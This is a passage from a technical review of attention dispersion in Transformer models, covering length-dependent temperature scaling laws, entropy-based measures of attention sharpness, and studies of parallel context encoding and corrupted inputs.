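| 16 | 98.6% | 0.059 | 0.99 |
| 64 | 94.3% | 0.015 | 0.96 |
| 256 | 81.3% | 0.0039 | 0.85 |
| 1,024 | 53.8% | 0.00098 | 0.59 |
| 4,096 | 22.6% | 0.00024 | 0.27 |
| 16,384 | 12.4% | 0.00006 | 0.08 |

The third column shows a confound in the experiment, which changes the number of competitors and the score contrast at the same time. Each priority keeps the same distribution, as Veličković and colleagues note, but more items share the interval from 0 to 1. For n uniform priorities, the expected gap between the two highest is 1/(n + 1), which falls from 1/17 at 16 items to 1/16,385 at 16,384. A continuous network gives similar scores to similar priorities, so the score gap shrinks too.

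The last column is calculated for comparison. It shows how the top item's weight would fall as the number of items grew if its score stayed 7.3 above competitors that all had the same score. The trained head had a harder task. Suppose its scores were ten times the priorities and the priorities were evenly spaced. Among 1,024 items, the top item would get a weight of 0.01. If all the competitors instead scored 10 below it, its weight would be 0.96. The number of items and the range of scores are practically the same in both cases, so nearly all of the difference comes from where the competitors' scores lie within that range.

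With proportional scores, the output at 1,024 items would blend roughly the hundred highest-priority items. Their classes are random, so the blend would contain little information about the top item's class. The network may also give the highest score to the item with the second or third highest priority, because the priorities are so close together. The fall in accuracy fits the theorem, but it doesn't isolate the effect of length. A cleaner test would keep the top priority a fixed distance above all the others while the set grows, as in the list with a single a.

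The ceiling on the spread still applies even though the priorities are real numbers rather than tokens from a finite vocabulary. The proof uses the finite vocabulary only to confine the inputs to a closed and bounded region, and the priorities already lie in one, the interval from 0 to 1.

### How temperature would have to change with length

Lowering the temperature on longer inputs might compensate for the flattening that more tokens cause at a constant temperature. If all competing tokens score the same fixed amount below the top token, 1/T has to grow in proportion to log n, where T is the temperature and n is the number of tokens.

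Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Attention Scaling in Long-Context Transformers*, prove a sharp version of this rule for a simplified attention layer. All token vectors have the same length, and every pair has the same cosine similarity ρ. Each token serves as its own query, key and value, so before the temperature is applied, its score with itself is 1 and its score with any other token is ρ. They set 1/T = γ ln n and let n grow. The outcome depends on whether γ is below or above 1/(1 − ρ):

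- Below this threshold, all the weights approach equal shares. Without residual connections, every token ends up pointing in the same direction after one layer.
- At the threshold, each token gives half of its weight to itself and half to all the others together.
- Above it, each token attends only to itself, and the layer returns its input unchanged.

For ρ = 0.5, the threshold is 2. The cosine similarity between two tokens after the layer is 1 below the threshold, 0.8 at it and 0.5 above it. A residual connection softens the collapse. If it adds back each token's vector at unit length, the similarity below the threshold rises only to 0.8. Gradients through the attention part also vanish below the threshold, so a layer there would be hard to train.

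This all-or-nothing behavior comes from the perfect symmetry. When Chen and colleagues let the similarities vary within a range, an intermediate regime can appear in which each token attends to a small group of relevant ones. The critical growth rate remains log n. The model assumes that the gaps stay about the same size as n grows. It also assumes that the token to be found is the query token itself, which is rarely true of a lookup.

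Existing methods scale attention scores with input length in different ways. Qwen, a family of language models from Alibaba, multiplies scores by log n divided by the logarithm of the training length once the input exceeds that length. Scalable-Softmax also uses log n. YaRN, a method for extending a model's context, applies a logarithmic factor to both queries and keys, so its scores grow with (log n)². Some theoretical papers derive √(log n) instead.

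### Where the different laws come from

The √(log n) law follows from treating the scores as random draws from a Gaussian distribution. With a standard deviation of 1 and an inverse temperature β, the exponentials of n scores add up to about n·exp(β²/2) as long as no single score dominates. The highest score is about √(2 ln n), so its exponential is about exp(β√(2 ln n)), which equals the sum when β = √(2 ln n). Because the highest score rises with n, β can grow more slowly than it would have to if the gap between the top score and the rest were constant.

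Hayase and Karakida explain both laws by counting N(t), the number of tokens whose scores are within t of the highest score. Their critical value of 1/T, written Λ, is the largest value of ln N(t)/t, so N(t) never exceeds exp(Λt). If 1/T is larger than Λ, the top token's weight is at least 1 − ΛT. This lower bound is 0.5 when 1/T is twice Λ and 0.9 when it is ten times Λ.

A few close competitors can determine the critical value of 1/T. Suppose that, among 1,000 tokens, nine score 0.5 below the highest and the other 990 score 4 below it. The distant group alone would give a critical value of ln(1,000)/4 ≈ 1.7, but the close group raises it to ln(10)/0.5 ≈ 4.6. Λ grows faster than log n if longer inputs bring closer competitors, and more slowly if the gaps widen with length.

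Polynomial growth is also possible. Bruno, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers*, study a fixed query and n keys drawn at random from a sphere in d dimensions. At inverse temperature β, softmax gives comparable weight to keys whose scores differ by about 1/β. On the sphere, these keys lie within a distance of roughly β^(−1/2) from the query's direction. The surface has d − 1 dimensions, so the expected number of keys in this patch is proportional to n·β^(−(d − 1)/2). Attention rests on a handful of keys when this number is close to 1, which requires

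$$\frac{1}{T} \propto n^{2/(d-1)}$$

If 1/T grows more slowly than the rate the formula gives, the patch fills with keys and every weight goes to zero, and if it grows faster, all the weight goes to the nearest key. In simulations with keys in five dimensions, the transition came at about √n, as the formula predicts.

In three dimensions, the scores of random keys are uniform over their range, like the priorities in the maximum-finding task. The law then makes 1/T proportional to n. A network whose scores were proportional to the priorities would need a thousandfold lower temperature for a set a thousand times as large. The following table compares the laws for an increase from 1,000 to 1,000,000 tokens:

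| How the scores lie | Critical 1/T grows like | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Competitors at a constant gap | log n | 2 times |
| Independent Gaussian scores | √(log n) | 1.4 times |
| Random keys on a sphere, 64 dimensions | n^(2/63) | 1.2 times |
| Random keys on a sphere, 5 dimensions | √n | 32 times |
| Random keys on a sphere, 3 dimensions | n | 1,000 times |

Each key in the original Transformer has 64 entries, and in 64 dimensions the polynomial law grows more slowly than log n over this range. If the keys lie on a surface with fewer dimensions, the law depends on that smaller number instead. Bruno and colleagues conclude that the laws differ because the competing scores are arranged differently, not because one of the models is wrong.

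Hayase and Karakida checked whether gap counting predicts the best temperature in trained models. They ran Qwen-7B-Chat, whose training length is 8,192 tokens, on books and scientific papers at 16,384 and 32,768 tokens. Beyond the training length, they multiplied the scores by (log n/log 8,192) raised to an exponent, and looked for the exponent with the lowest prediction loss. The best exponent was 2.5 at 16,384 tokens and 2 at 32,768, compared with Qwen's own value of 1. The gap counts, which come from the scores alone, gave about 2.3 and 1.75.

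They also trained a model with GPT-2's architecture from scratch, with a learned multiplier for each position up to 1,024. The multipliers grew with exponents between 0.35 and 0.46, while the exponents estimated from the gap counts were between 0.52 and 0.69. In both models, the gap counts correctly indicated whether the best exponent was above or below 1.

Exponents of 1 and 2 produce similar adjustments at 32,768 tokens, multiplying Qwen's scores by 1.15 and 1.33 respectively. Over such a narrow range, a power of log n is hard to distinguish from a small power of n. The gap counts for Qwen also came from only nine documents. The method takes the scores as given, so it can identify a suitable temperature for a trained model but cannot predict how the model's score gaps will change on longer inputs.

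### A larger pool also has a stronger best competitor

The constant-gap calculation assumes that new competitors score no higher than the old ones. If their scores vary at random, the highest score tends to rise as the pool grows. The highest of 1,000 draws from a Gaussian distribution is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, rising to about 4.9 for a million draws.

Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, turn this into a limit on accuracy. In their model, one piece of evidence has a score of at most g, and N distractors have independent Gaussian scores with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. They assume that accuracy is no better than some base rate A₀ whenever the evidence gets less than a share r of the weight. Expected accuracy is then at most

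$$A_0 + (1 - A_0)\left[\Phi\left(\frac{g + T\ln\frac{1-r}{r}}{\sigma}\right)\right]^N$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian draw is below x. The term in square brackets is the probability that one distractor stays below the level at which it would, by itself, push the evidence under the share r. All N distractors have to stay below it. To keep accuracy above the base rate, the evidence score must grow roughly like σ√(2 ln N).

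Suppose σ = 1, the evidence score is 4 and the required share is one half. The probability that no distractor outscores the evidence is 0.97 for 1,000 distractors, 0.73 for 10,000 and 0.04 for 100,000. With a share of one half, the logarithm in the formula is zero, so these probabilities don't depend on temperature. If a distractor outscores the evidence, which is a case of misranking, the evidence gets less than half of the weight at any temperature.

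Dispersion begins much earlier in the same example. At a temperature of 1, each distractor adds about 1.65 to the softmax denominator on average, while the evidence adds 54.6, so about 33 distractors take half of the weight. It takes about 22,000 distractors before one of them is more likely than not to outscore the evidence. Between these two counts, the evidence usually still has the highest score but gets less than half of the weight. When it does have the highest score, a low enough temperature would give it most of the weight again.

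Gaussian scores have no upper limit, but scores in a Transformer with a finite vocabulary do, so the best competitor's score cannot rise forever in a real model. But the evidence's score has the same limit, so a competitor can still match it if the pool is large enough. In the maximum-finding task, for example, the priorities are drawn uniformly, and as the pool grows, the second-highest priority gets closer to the highest while both approach 1.

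In the formula, Ghaffari and colleagues use N to count only effective distractors, those with a realistic chance of scoring close to the evidence, rather than every token in the input. They describe their model, which has a single head and independent scores, as a stress test and don't claim it explains every failure on long inputs. Tokens in the same passage tend to have related scores, so a long passage may add fewer independent chances of a high score than its length suggests.

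## How dispersion is measured

A model with 32 layers of 32 heads computes about a million attention rows for a text of 1,000 tokens, so researchers have to summarize them. They usually use entropy, but they can't tell from entropy alone whether the important tokens have lost weight. Entropy can rise even if the weight on those tokens hasn't fallen, and it can stay the same when they have lost almost all of it.

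### The same rows under different measures

Suppose the important token in a row of 101 tokens has half of the weight, and the other 100 tokens share the rest equally. Call this row A. In row B, a distractor has half of the weight, and the important token is one of the 100 that share the rest. Row C is like row A but has 10,000 competitors. At a temperature of 1, common measures give:

| Measure | Row A | Row B | Row C |
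|---|---|---|---|
| Raw entropy | 3.00 | 3.00 | 5.30 |
| Entropy divided by ln n | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Entropy over the ten largest weights | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| Largest weight | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mass on the important token | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Important token's score minus the highest competing score | 4.6 | −4.6 | 9.2 |

Rows A and B have the same entropy in every version, but the important token has a hundred times as much weight in A. Raw entropy is higher in C than in A only because n is larger. The important token still has half the weight, and more tokens share the other half. Normalized entropy is slightly lower in C, and entropy over the ten largest weights is almost zero. A researcher could therefore describe C as more dispersed than A, slightly sharper or much sharper, depending on the measure.

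### Versions of entropy

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, compare several versions of attention entropy in language models that they train on math problems. The raw version is the Shannon entropy H used so far, whose maximum, ln n, grows with the number of tokens n. A head that averages its whole input has an entropy of 4.6 for 100 tokens and 9.2 for 10,000, though it performs the same operation on both.

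Dividing by the maximum gives the normalized entropy:

$$H_{\text{norm}} = \frac{H}{\ln n}$$

Normalized entropy, H / ln n, runs from 0 to 1, and *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026) uses it to make values comparable across different numbers of image patches. But dividing by ln n removes the effect of length only for completely flat rows. If a row of 100 tokens has an entropy of 2.61 and each token is repeated 100 times with the same score, the entropy rises by ln 100, to 7.21, and the normalized entropy rises from 0.57 to 0.78. The difference ln n − H stays at 2.0, so it is the better measure for detecting whether the distribution of scores has changed.

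Another version keeps only a set S of tokens and rescales their weights to a total of 1:

$$H_S = -\sum_{i \in S} \tilde{a}_i \ln \tilde{a}_i, \qquad \tilde{a}_i = \frac{a_i}{\sum_{j \in S} a_j}$$

If S contains the k largest weights, the entropy describes how the top k tokens divide their weight among themselves. Li and colleagues use k = 256. This version doesn't measure how much weight moves from the top k tokens to the rest. With k = 10, for example, if each of the top ten weights shrinks by a factor of ten, so that their total falls from 0.9 to 0.09, their entropy doesn't change.

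S can also be a fixed set of positions, such as the first 256 that Li and colleagues use, so that rows of different lengths have the same maximum entropy. The result then depends on whether the set includes the important token. Over the first 101 positions of row C, the entropy is 0.10 if the important token is among them and 4.62, the maximum, if it isn't.

Rényi entropy, which *Rényi Attention Entropy for Patch Pruning* (2026) applies to image models, has an adjustable order α that controls how much the largest weights count:

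$$H_\alpha = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\ln \sum_i a_i^\alpha$$

At α = 2, the effective number of tokens is about 4 in both row A and row C, compared with 20 and 200 under Shannon entropy, because the thousands of tiny weights add little once squared. This version still can't distinguish A from B.

The version of entropy used can reverse a finding. Li and colleagues compared generated tokens whose attention was concentrated with tokens whose attention was diffuse. Under raw entropy, the diffuse group appeared to draw on more distant text, partly because tokens late in a response have more text to attend to. Under normalized entropy, the concentrated group drew on slightly more distant text. Under every version they tried, however, the concentrated group needed fewer positions to accumulate a given share of the weight. That count is also a useful measure, though it depends on the chosen share. In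 row A, it is one token for half of the weight and 81 for nine tenths.

The largest weight in a row is an even simpler measure. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (Varre, Rofin and Flammarion, 2026) uses its average to compare two 7-billion-parameter language models, one with softmax attention and one with sigmoid attention, which weights each token separately. Attention was much more concentrated in the softmax model. But the largest weight may belong to a distractor, and it drops from 1 to 0.5 when a head divides its attention equally between two important tokens instead of attending to just one.

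### Measures that use the important tokens

The mass on important tokens, m, directly shows whether they lose weight under shift. It should be compared with a baseline, because k important tokens among n have a mass of k/n even when all weights are equal. If 15 of 20 tokens are important, a flat row has m = 0.75.

To compare rows with different k and n, the earlier formula for the required gap can be applied in reverse, turning a measured mass into an average gap:

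$$G = \ln\frac{m}{1-m} + \ln\frac{n-k}{k}$$

At a temperature of 1, G equals the logarithm of a ratio for any scores. The ratio is the average exponentiated score of the important tokens divided by the average for the other tokens. G is 0 for a flat row, 4.6 for row A and 9.2 for row C. If the mass on the important tokens drops as inputs get longer but G stays the same, the extra tokens account for the loss. If G also drops, score contrast has weakened too.

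A ranking measure gives the fraction of the most attended tokens that are important. Zhang and colleagues use the top 5 percent. The fraction depends only on the order of the scores, so it can detect misranking but not dispersion. Shrinking every score gap to a hundredth of its size would leave it unchanged. Its range also depends on how many tokens are important. With one important token among 101, even a perfect ranking gives 0.2, because only one of the top five tokens can be important.

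Score gaps compare tokens before softmax is applied. The gap between an important token and its strongest competitor is negative when the row is misranked. The gap to the average competitor can stay large even when one competitor scores nearly as high as the important token. When one competitor's score rose to 3 in the earlier row of 20 tokens, the average gap fell only from 4 to 3.84, while the gap to the strongest competitor fell to 1. Neither gap alone determines the important token's weight, which also depends on the number of tokens and the temperature.

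### Identifying important tokens without circularity

Researchers need to choose the important tokens by a criterion that doesn't use the attention weights. If they chose the most attended tokens, the attention on them would be high by construction.

In a synthetic test, researchers know where the needed information is because they put it there. Mudarisov and colleagues measured attention to a supporting fact this way in BABILong. However, early layers can copy a planted fact into the vector of a nearby token, and a later head can retrieve it from there, so the attention mass on the original tokens may underestimate how much of the fact the head reads. Such mixing also affects what can be inferred from attention weights in general. *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) found that the amount of context mixed into each item before the attention layer had a marked effect on how many attended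 items influenced the decision.

For natural text, people can mark the relevant words before seeing the attention weights. Their choices show what the task requires, which may differ from what the model uses. *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a BERT model that classified a harmless sentence as hate speech. The model should have relied on "adore" and "you", but it had learned to associate "Girl" with hateful text. Low attention mass on the annotated words would be a real failure here, but one of misranking rather than dispersion.

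Masking experiments test whether a proposed set of tokens matters. Zhang and colleagues chose tokens based on the structure and timing of past interactions and masked them. As a control, they masked the same number of random tokens instead. For one model on data about US legislators, average precision fell from 71.1 to 57.4 percent with the chosen tokens masked and to 61.6 percent with the random ones masked. Masking that many tokens at random would therefore have caused 9.5 points of the 13.7-point drop, and the choice of tokens accounts for the remaining 4.2. The random sets could include some of the chosen tokens, so 4.2 may be an underestimate.

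Masking is less suitable for finding the important tokens on shifted inputs. If attention has dispersed so far that the model no longer uses a token, removing that token changes little, so it would appear unimportant even if the task depends on it. The criterion for importance should therefore come from the task or from familiar data, and stay the same under shift.

### Sinks and unnecessary sharpness

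An attention sink lowers entropy without adding useful focus, so researchers can remove it and rescale the row. However, this can hide a loss of weight on the important token. If the sink's score in the earlier example rises from 6 to 8, the important token's weight falls from 0.11 to 0.02, but the rescaled row stays the same. Researchers therefore need to report the sink's weight too.

A head's measured dispersion also depends on the positions at which it is measured. Varre and colleagues trained small models on a lookup task in which most input positions contained random tokens and required no lookup. They counted a head as a sink head if, at those positions, it put more than 90 percent of its weight on the first token. The same head could perform the lookup at other positions, so an average over all positions would mix those where it does the lookup with those where no lookup is needed.

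Training can also sharpen attention more than the task requires. Varre and colleagues prove this for a simplified model that learns one row of scores and the corresponding values. With a logistic loss, training in infinitesimal steps moves all the weight to one token, although an even mixture could produce the same output. With a squared loss, the sharpening is generally only partial. Entropy can therefore rise from such a sharp starting point without the model losing anything the task requires.

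More diffuse attention can help on unfamiliar inputs. Attanasio and colleagues trained BERT with an added reward for high attention entropy and tested it on artificial sentences about women, half of them hateful. Its score for telling hateful sentences from harmless ones rose from 71.0 to 80.1, where 50 is chance. *DnA* (2026) notes that for image models, whether high or low entropy is desirable depends on the task.

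### Averages that hide the relevant heads

Suppose ten of a model's 1,024 heads retrieve facts, and the entropy of each rises from 0.5 to 5 while the other heads stay the same. The model's average entropy rises by only 0.04. A change that disables retrieval could therefore be smaller than the ordinary variation between documents.

The order of averaging also affects the measured entropy. Zhai and colleagues calculate the entropy of each row and then average over rows, heads and examples. Li and colleagues first average the weights of all the heads in a layer and then calculate the entropy. If 32 heads each put all their weight on a different token, the first method gives 0 and the second gives ln 32, or 3.47. Averaging the weights first makes these sharp heads look diffuse.

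Attanasio and colleagues also average the heads, then apply a second softmax to the averaged weights. Because these weights lie between 0 and 1, their differences are small, and the second softmax flattens them. For 20 tokens, even a row that had all its weight on one token ends up with a largest weight of 0.13 and an entropy of 2.95, close to the maximum of 3.00. The resulting entropies can't be compared with ordinary attention entropy.

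### Logarithms, rounding and negative weights

Entropy is 1.44 times as large in bits, which use base-2 logarithms, as it is with natural logarithms. Zhang and colleagues write only "log" in their formula and report an entropy of 3.94 for one dataset. Their own model normally reads 21 tokens at a time, which limits the entropy to 3.04 with natural logarithms and 4.39 in bits. The reported value must therefore be in bits or come from rows of more than 21 tokens. An entropy of 3.94 corresponds to about 15 equally weighted tokens if it is in bits, and about 51 if it uses natural logarithms.

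Very small weights can disappear through rounding. The smallest positive number in the 16-bit format float16 is about 6 × 10⁻⁸. If a million tokens have weights of 2 × 10⁻⁸ each and one token has the remaining 0.98, the entropy is 0.37. After rounding, the million weights become zero, and the calculated entropy is only 0.02. The format bfloat16 can represent much smaller numbers but keeps only two or three significant digits, so tiny weights can get lost when a program adds them to a larger total. It is safer to calculate the entropy from the scores in 32-bit arithmetic:

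$$H = \ln \sum_j \exp(s_j/T) - \sum_j a_j \frac{s_j}{T}$$

Some alternatives to softmax produce negative weights, and Shannon entropy is undefined for these. Differential attention, for example, subtracts one softmax row from another. To compute an entropy, Zhang and colleagues set the negative results to zero and rescale the rest to sum to 1. This tends to lower the entropy because it removes tokens from the row. If the subtraction gives 0.15, −0.05, −0.05 and −0.05, only the first token remains and the entropy is 0. The other three tokens still affect the output, however, and using rescaled absolute values instead would give an entropy of 1.24.

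Clipping negative weights can also remove an attention sink. In the small language models that *Integral Transformer* (2025) examined, an average of 41 percent of differential-attention heads gave the first token a negative weight. Removing a sink can raise the entropy if the sink dominated the original row, so comparisons between softmax and differential attention also need to include the mass on important tokens. On the legislator data, Zhang and colleagues measured a drop in entropy from 2.91 to 2.31 with differential attention, while the mass on their chosen tokens rose only from 0.777 to 0.780.

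Sigmoid attention weights are all positive but don't add up to 1. Dividing them by their total makes it possible to calculate their entropy, but discards information about how strongly the head responded overall.

### What a high weight proves about influence

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) challenged the common practice of treating attention weights as the importance of each input. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), they compared the weights with the gradient of the output with respect to each input, and with the change in output after removing one input. The weights did not correlate consistently with either. Jain and Wallace also shuffled the weights and searched for very different weights that kept the output similar, which they often found.

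A reply titled *Attention is not not Explanation* disputed what the alternative weights proved. According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), the reply found that these weights performed less reliably than the learned ones. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) argues that this result weakens Jain and Wallace's claim without showing that attention explains predictions. Its own results were more favorable to attention as an explanation, and the attention modules it tested were robust to adversarial changes in the weights.

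*Is Attention Interpretable?* found that the input with the highest attention weight often affected the model's decision more than one with a lower weight, but in many cases it had little effect. The weights also often failed to identify the set of inputs that mattered most to the decision.

In Transformers, part of the reason is that a weight multiplies a value vector. *Contribution Weights* defines a token's contribution to the attention output as

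$$c_i = a_i \, \frac{\|v_i\|}{\|o\|} \, \cos(o, v_i)$$

where o is the output and v_i is the value vector after the layer's output matrix. The cosine is negative when a token's value opposes the output. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, attention weights alone accounted for 5.5 percent of the variance in contributions, or 45 percent without the first token. Weight and direction together accounted for 83 percent without the first token. These figures describe the output of attention, not the model's final prediction. But when the researchers removed tokens from four language models, raw attention weights were also the worst of four measures at identifying the tokens that affected predictions.

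The first token's value vector tended to point away from the others, and shrinking it towards zero steadily worsened LLaMA's predictions. So a sink can influence the model without carrying the information a task needs.

A high attention weight clearly affected the prediction in one of Varre and colleagues' experiments. Every token in an input revealed the correct class, but attention concentrated on a few. In a model with one layer and one head, changing one token was often enough to reverse the prediction. This effect gradually disappeared with more heads and layers, because different heads relied on different tokens.

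Low weights matter more to the dispersion hypothesis than high ones. A token's direct effect on a head's output can't be larger than its weight times the length of its value vector, so a very small weight limits what the head passes on from that token. The information may still reach the prediction through another head or token. If a model gives the same answers when its attention weights are shuffled, as in Jain and Wallace's test, flatter weights are unlikely to explain its errors.

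### The minimum set of measurements

To show that attention disperses in one trained model, researchers need familiar and shifted inputs, and they must identify the important tokens in each beforehand. To test the effect of length alone, they should pair each familiar input with a shifted one that contains the same question and facts.

Researchers need to choose the heads before looking at the shifted inputs. Suitable heads put high attention mass on the important tokens, and disabling them harms the model's answers. The baseline should come from a second set of familiar inputs, because heads chosen for their unusually high mass on one set will tend to have lower mass on any other, even without a shift.

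For each selected head, at the positions where the task requires a lookup, the measurements are:

- the number of tokens and of important tokens, and the temperature
- the important tokens' score gaps to the strongest competitor, and G, both without the sink
- the mass on important tokens and the weight on the sink, both from the full row
- the entropy without the sink, with the base of the logarithm stated
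- the important tokens' contributions to the output, and whether the model's answer was correct

With one important token, the main possibilities look like this:

| Change under shift | Important token's rank, without the sink | G | Mass on the important token | Entropy without the sink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker score contrast | Still first | Lower | Lower | Higher |
| More tokens at the same contrast | Still first | Unchanged | Lower | Higher |
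| Misranking | No longer first | Usually lower | Lower | Higher or lower |
| More weight on the sink | Still first | Unchanged | Lower | Unchanged |
| Errors from elsewhere in the model | Still first | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Dispersion includes spreading caused by weaker contrast between attention scores and spreading caused by added tokens. A head may disperse on some inputs and rank tokens wrongly on others, so researchers should classify each input before averaging.

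## Whether unfamiliar inputs weaken score contrast

If the number of tokens stays the same, attention can flatten only when the scores change. Experiments on unfamiliar inputs of fixed length have found both flattening and sharpening. A language model's attention flattens when the model has to combine passages it processed separately. In a small Transformer trained on regression, attention sharpens when a number lies outside the training range. Blur and noise change the sharpness of an image model's attention in opposite directions in the early and later layers. Whether distribution shift weakens score contrast therefore depends on how it changes the queries and keys.

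### How a shift can shrink score gaps

Let x_i be the vector of token i as it enters an attention layer, y the vector that produces the query, and W_Q and W_K the query and key matrices. The score gap between tokens i and j is

$$s_i - s_j = \frac{(W_Q\,y)\cdot W_K(x_i - x_j)}{\sqrt{d_k}} = \frac{\|q\|\,\|k_i - k_j\|\cos\theta}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

where θ is the angle between the query and the difference between the two keys. The gap shrinks if the query gets shorter, if the keys move closer together, or if their difference turns away from the query's direction.

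Attention may spread out because a head responds weakly to features that were rare or absent in training. Under plain gradient descent, every update to the first layer's key matrix is a combination of training tokens' vectors. If none of those vectors has a component in some direction, training never changes the matrix's response to that direction. Weight decay, a common technique that steadily shrinks parameters, then weakens the response further. Suppose an unfamiliar difference between tokens gives a score gap of 0.5, where a familiar difference of the same size gives 4. In the earlier row of 20 tokens with equal competitors, the important token's weight would be 0.08 instead of 0.74.

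Without weight decay, the matrix keeps its random initial response to the new direction, which isn't necessarily small. An unfamiliar feature could therefore produce large but meaningless score gaps. The tokens would then be ranked wrongly, though the attention row might still look sharp.

A shift can also change the lengths of the keys. If every key becomes half as long and keeps its direction, every gap between scores halves, which has the same effect as doubling the temperature. If only some keys shrink, the ranking can change too.

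Flat attention in an early layer adds nearly the same average vector to every token, and layer normalization then rescales the tokens, which can bring them closer together. The rescaling is what shrinks the score gaps in the next layer, because adding the same vector to every token moves all the keys by the same amount and leaves the gaps unchanged. For example, two perpendicular token vectors of length 1 are 1.41 apart. Adding the same vector of length 3, perpendicular to both, makes each about 3.16 long, and scaling them back to length 1 leaves them 0.45 apart. For a fixed query, the gap between their scores falls to about a third of its original size, as if the softmax temperature had risen from 1 to 3.2.

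A head that averages its input during training also has this effect on familiar inputs, so later layers can learn to compensate. Only a change from what they saw in training would hurt their performance. The example shows one way flattening could pass from layer to layer, as Veličković and colleagues expect but could not prove for deep networks.

### What the bound on the spread leaves open

Written as a formula, with the usual division by √d_k, the limit that Veličković and colleagues give for the spread δ is

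$$\delta \le \frac{2}{\sqrt{d_k}}\,\sigma_Q\,\sigma_K\,\|y\|\,\max_i\|x_i\|$$

Here σ_Q and σ_K are the largest singular values of the two matrices, the most each matrix can stretch a vector. The query is therefore at most σ_Q‖y‖ long, and no key is longer than σ_K times the length of the longest token vector. The difference between two keys can be at most twice as long as that, and only if they point in opposite directions. The dot product of the query with this difference can't exceed the query's length times the difference's length.

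The bound can have almost the same value for an ordinary sentence and for random characters, because the trained matrices are the same for every input and layer normalization gives the input vectors similar lengths whether or not the content is familiar. The bound therefore doesn't imply that unfamiliar inputs narrow the spread of scores. In the example with 20 tokens, the gap could fall from 4 to 0.5 with almost no change in the bound.

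The actual spread can also be far below the bound, which assumes that the query and keys all lie in the directions the matrices stretch most.

The same steps give a more informative limit for a single gap:

$$|s_i - s_j| \le \frac{\sigma_Q\,\sigma_K\,\|y\|\,\|x_i - x_j\|}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

This limit falls when the token vectors become more alike, so it accounts for earlier layers producing more uniform inputs. It doesn't account for a weak response to new features, because it uses the most each matrix can stretch any vector rather than how much it stretches the actual difference between token vectors. Measurements on trained models are needed to determine whether distribution shift shrinks the score gaps.

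### Passages that a model encodes separately

A language model normally reads a long text as one sequence, in which each token can attend to all earlier ones. Parallel context encoding saves computation by splitting the text into pieces and processing each piece separately. Tokens in the question at the end can still attend to every token in every piece, so the number of tokens competing for attention stays the same, but their keys and values differ from those the model would compute if it read the text as one sequence.

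Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Entropy is a Key Factor*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B without retraining it. The tasks were predicting the next words of a text, classifying a sentence with the help of labeled examples, answering questions from retrieved documents, and looking up planted facts. These are the results for inputs of about 8,000 tokens. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better, and the other columns give percentages of correct answers.

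| Pieces | Perplexity | Classification | Questions on documents | Fact lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary encoding) | 5.35 | 66.0 | 60.3 | 99.5 |
| 8 | 6.92 | 44.4 | 48.8 | 41.0 |
| 16 | 7.97 | 34.0 | 41.8 | 2.2 |
| 64 | 10.46 | 10.8 | 33.0 | 0.0 |

Performance collapsed first on lookup, which needs the sharpest attention. The attention entropy of the final tokens, averaged over all layers and heads, was much higher than with ordinary encoding. On the word-prediction task, entropy and performance correlated at about 0.95. Mistral and Qwen models showed similar trends.

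The correlation is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Entropy rises and predictions get worse as the number of pieces grows, so anything else that changes steadily with that number would also correlate with performance. Zhang, Wang and colleagues warn that the correlation doesn't establish a cause.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues trace the higher entropy under parallel encoding to smaller average absolute scores and shorter key vectors. In ordinary text, keys tend to get longer along the sequence, but with parallel encoding this growth restarts with each piece. The first tokens of a piece, which act as attention sinks, have especially short keys. The reason for this pattern is unclear. They point to complex interactions with layer normalization and the feedforward layers, but leave the explanation to later work.

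The average absolute score can fall without the gaps between scores shrinking. Scores of 6, 5, 5 and 5 have an average absolute value of 5.25, and scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0 have one of 0.25, but both rows give the same weights. Entropy is better evidence here because, with the same number of tokens, it can rise only if some of the gaps change.

But the score gaps that changed may not be those between important and ordinary tokens. Each piece has its own sink, so a text split into 64 pieces has 64 sinks. The earlier row of 20 tokens had a sink at 6, an important token at 4 and eighteen others at 0. If three of those others also become sinks at 6, the important token is still 4 above the ordinary tokens, but its weight falls from 0.11 to 0.03 and the effective number of tokens rises from 1.9 to 4.7. Extra sinks can therefore raise the entropy and take weight from the important token even if the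 model still separates that token from ordinary text as well as before.

One of the two fixes Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried supports this reading. They put the same short prefix in front of every piece, so they all shared one set of sinks. The scores grew, the entropy fell and performance improved. The wording of the prefix hardly mattered, and even line breaks could work.

Their other repair keeps only the few pieces that contain the highest attention weights. With 64 pieces, the best settings raised the classification score from 10.8 to 36.2 percent, questions on documents from 33.0 to 49.5, and fact lookup from 0 to 24.9. All three scores remained below those with ordinary encoding. Entropy sometimes fell below its ordinary level, so returning it to normal was not enough to restore normal performance. Besides sharpening attention, the repair deletes most of the distractors.

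To separate the effect of the scores from that of the content attention retrieves, Zhang, Wang and colleagues also tested keys from ordinary encoding with values from the separately processed pieces. If wrong keys were the only problem, this should have beaten any partial repair. It did on word prediction, but not consistently on the other tasks, so the values also cause some of the damage. A token in a separately processed piece has never drawn on the text before that piece, so its value vector lacks information from that text, and sharper attention can't restore it.

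The study is good evidence that a shift in structure can flatten attention at a fixed length. It is less clear how much of the flattening comes from lower contrast between important and ordinary tokens and how much comes from the extra sinks. Encoding the pieces separately also reuses the same positions in each one, which is another difference from training.

### Corrupted images

Image models allow a similar comparison. A vision Transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token, so blur or noise changes the content without changing the number of tokens. Blur also makes neighboring patches more alike, which might bring their keys closer together and flatten attention.

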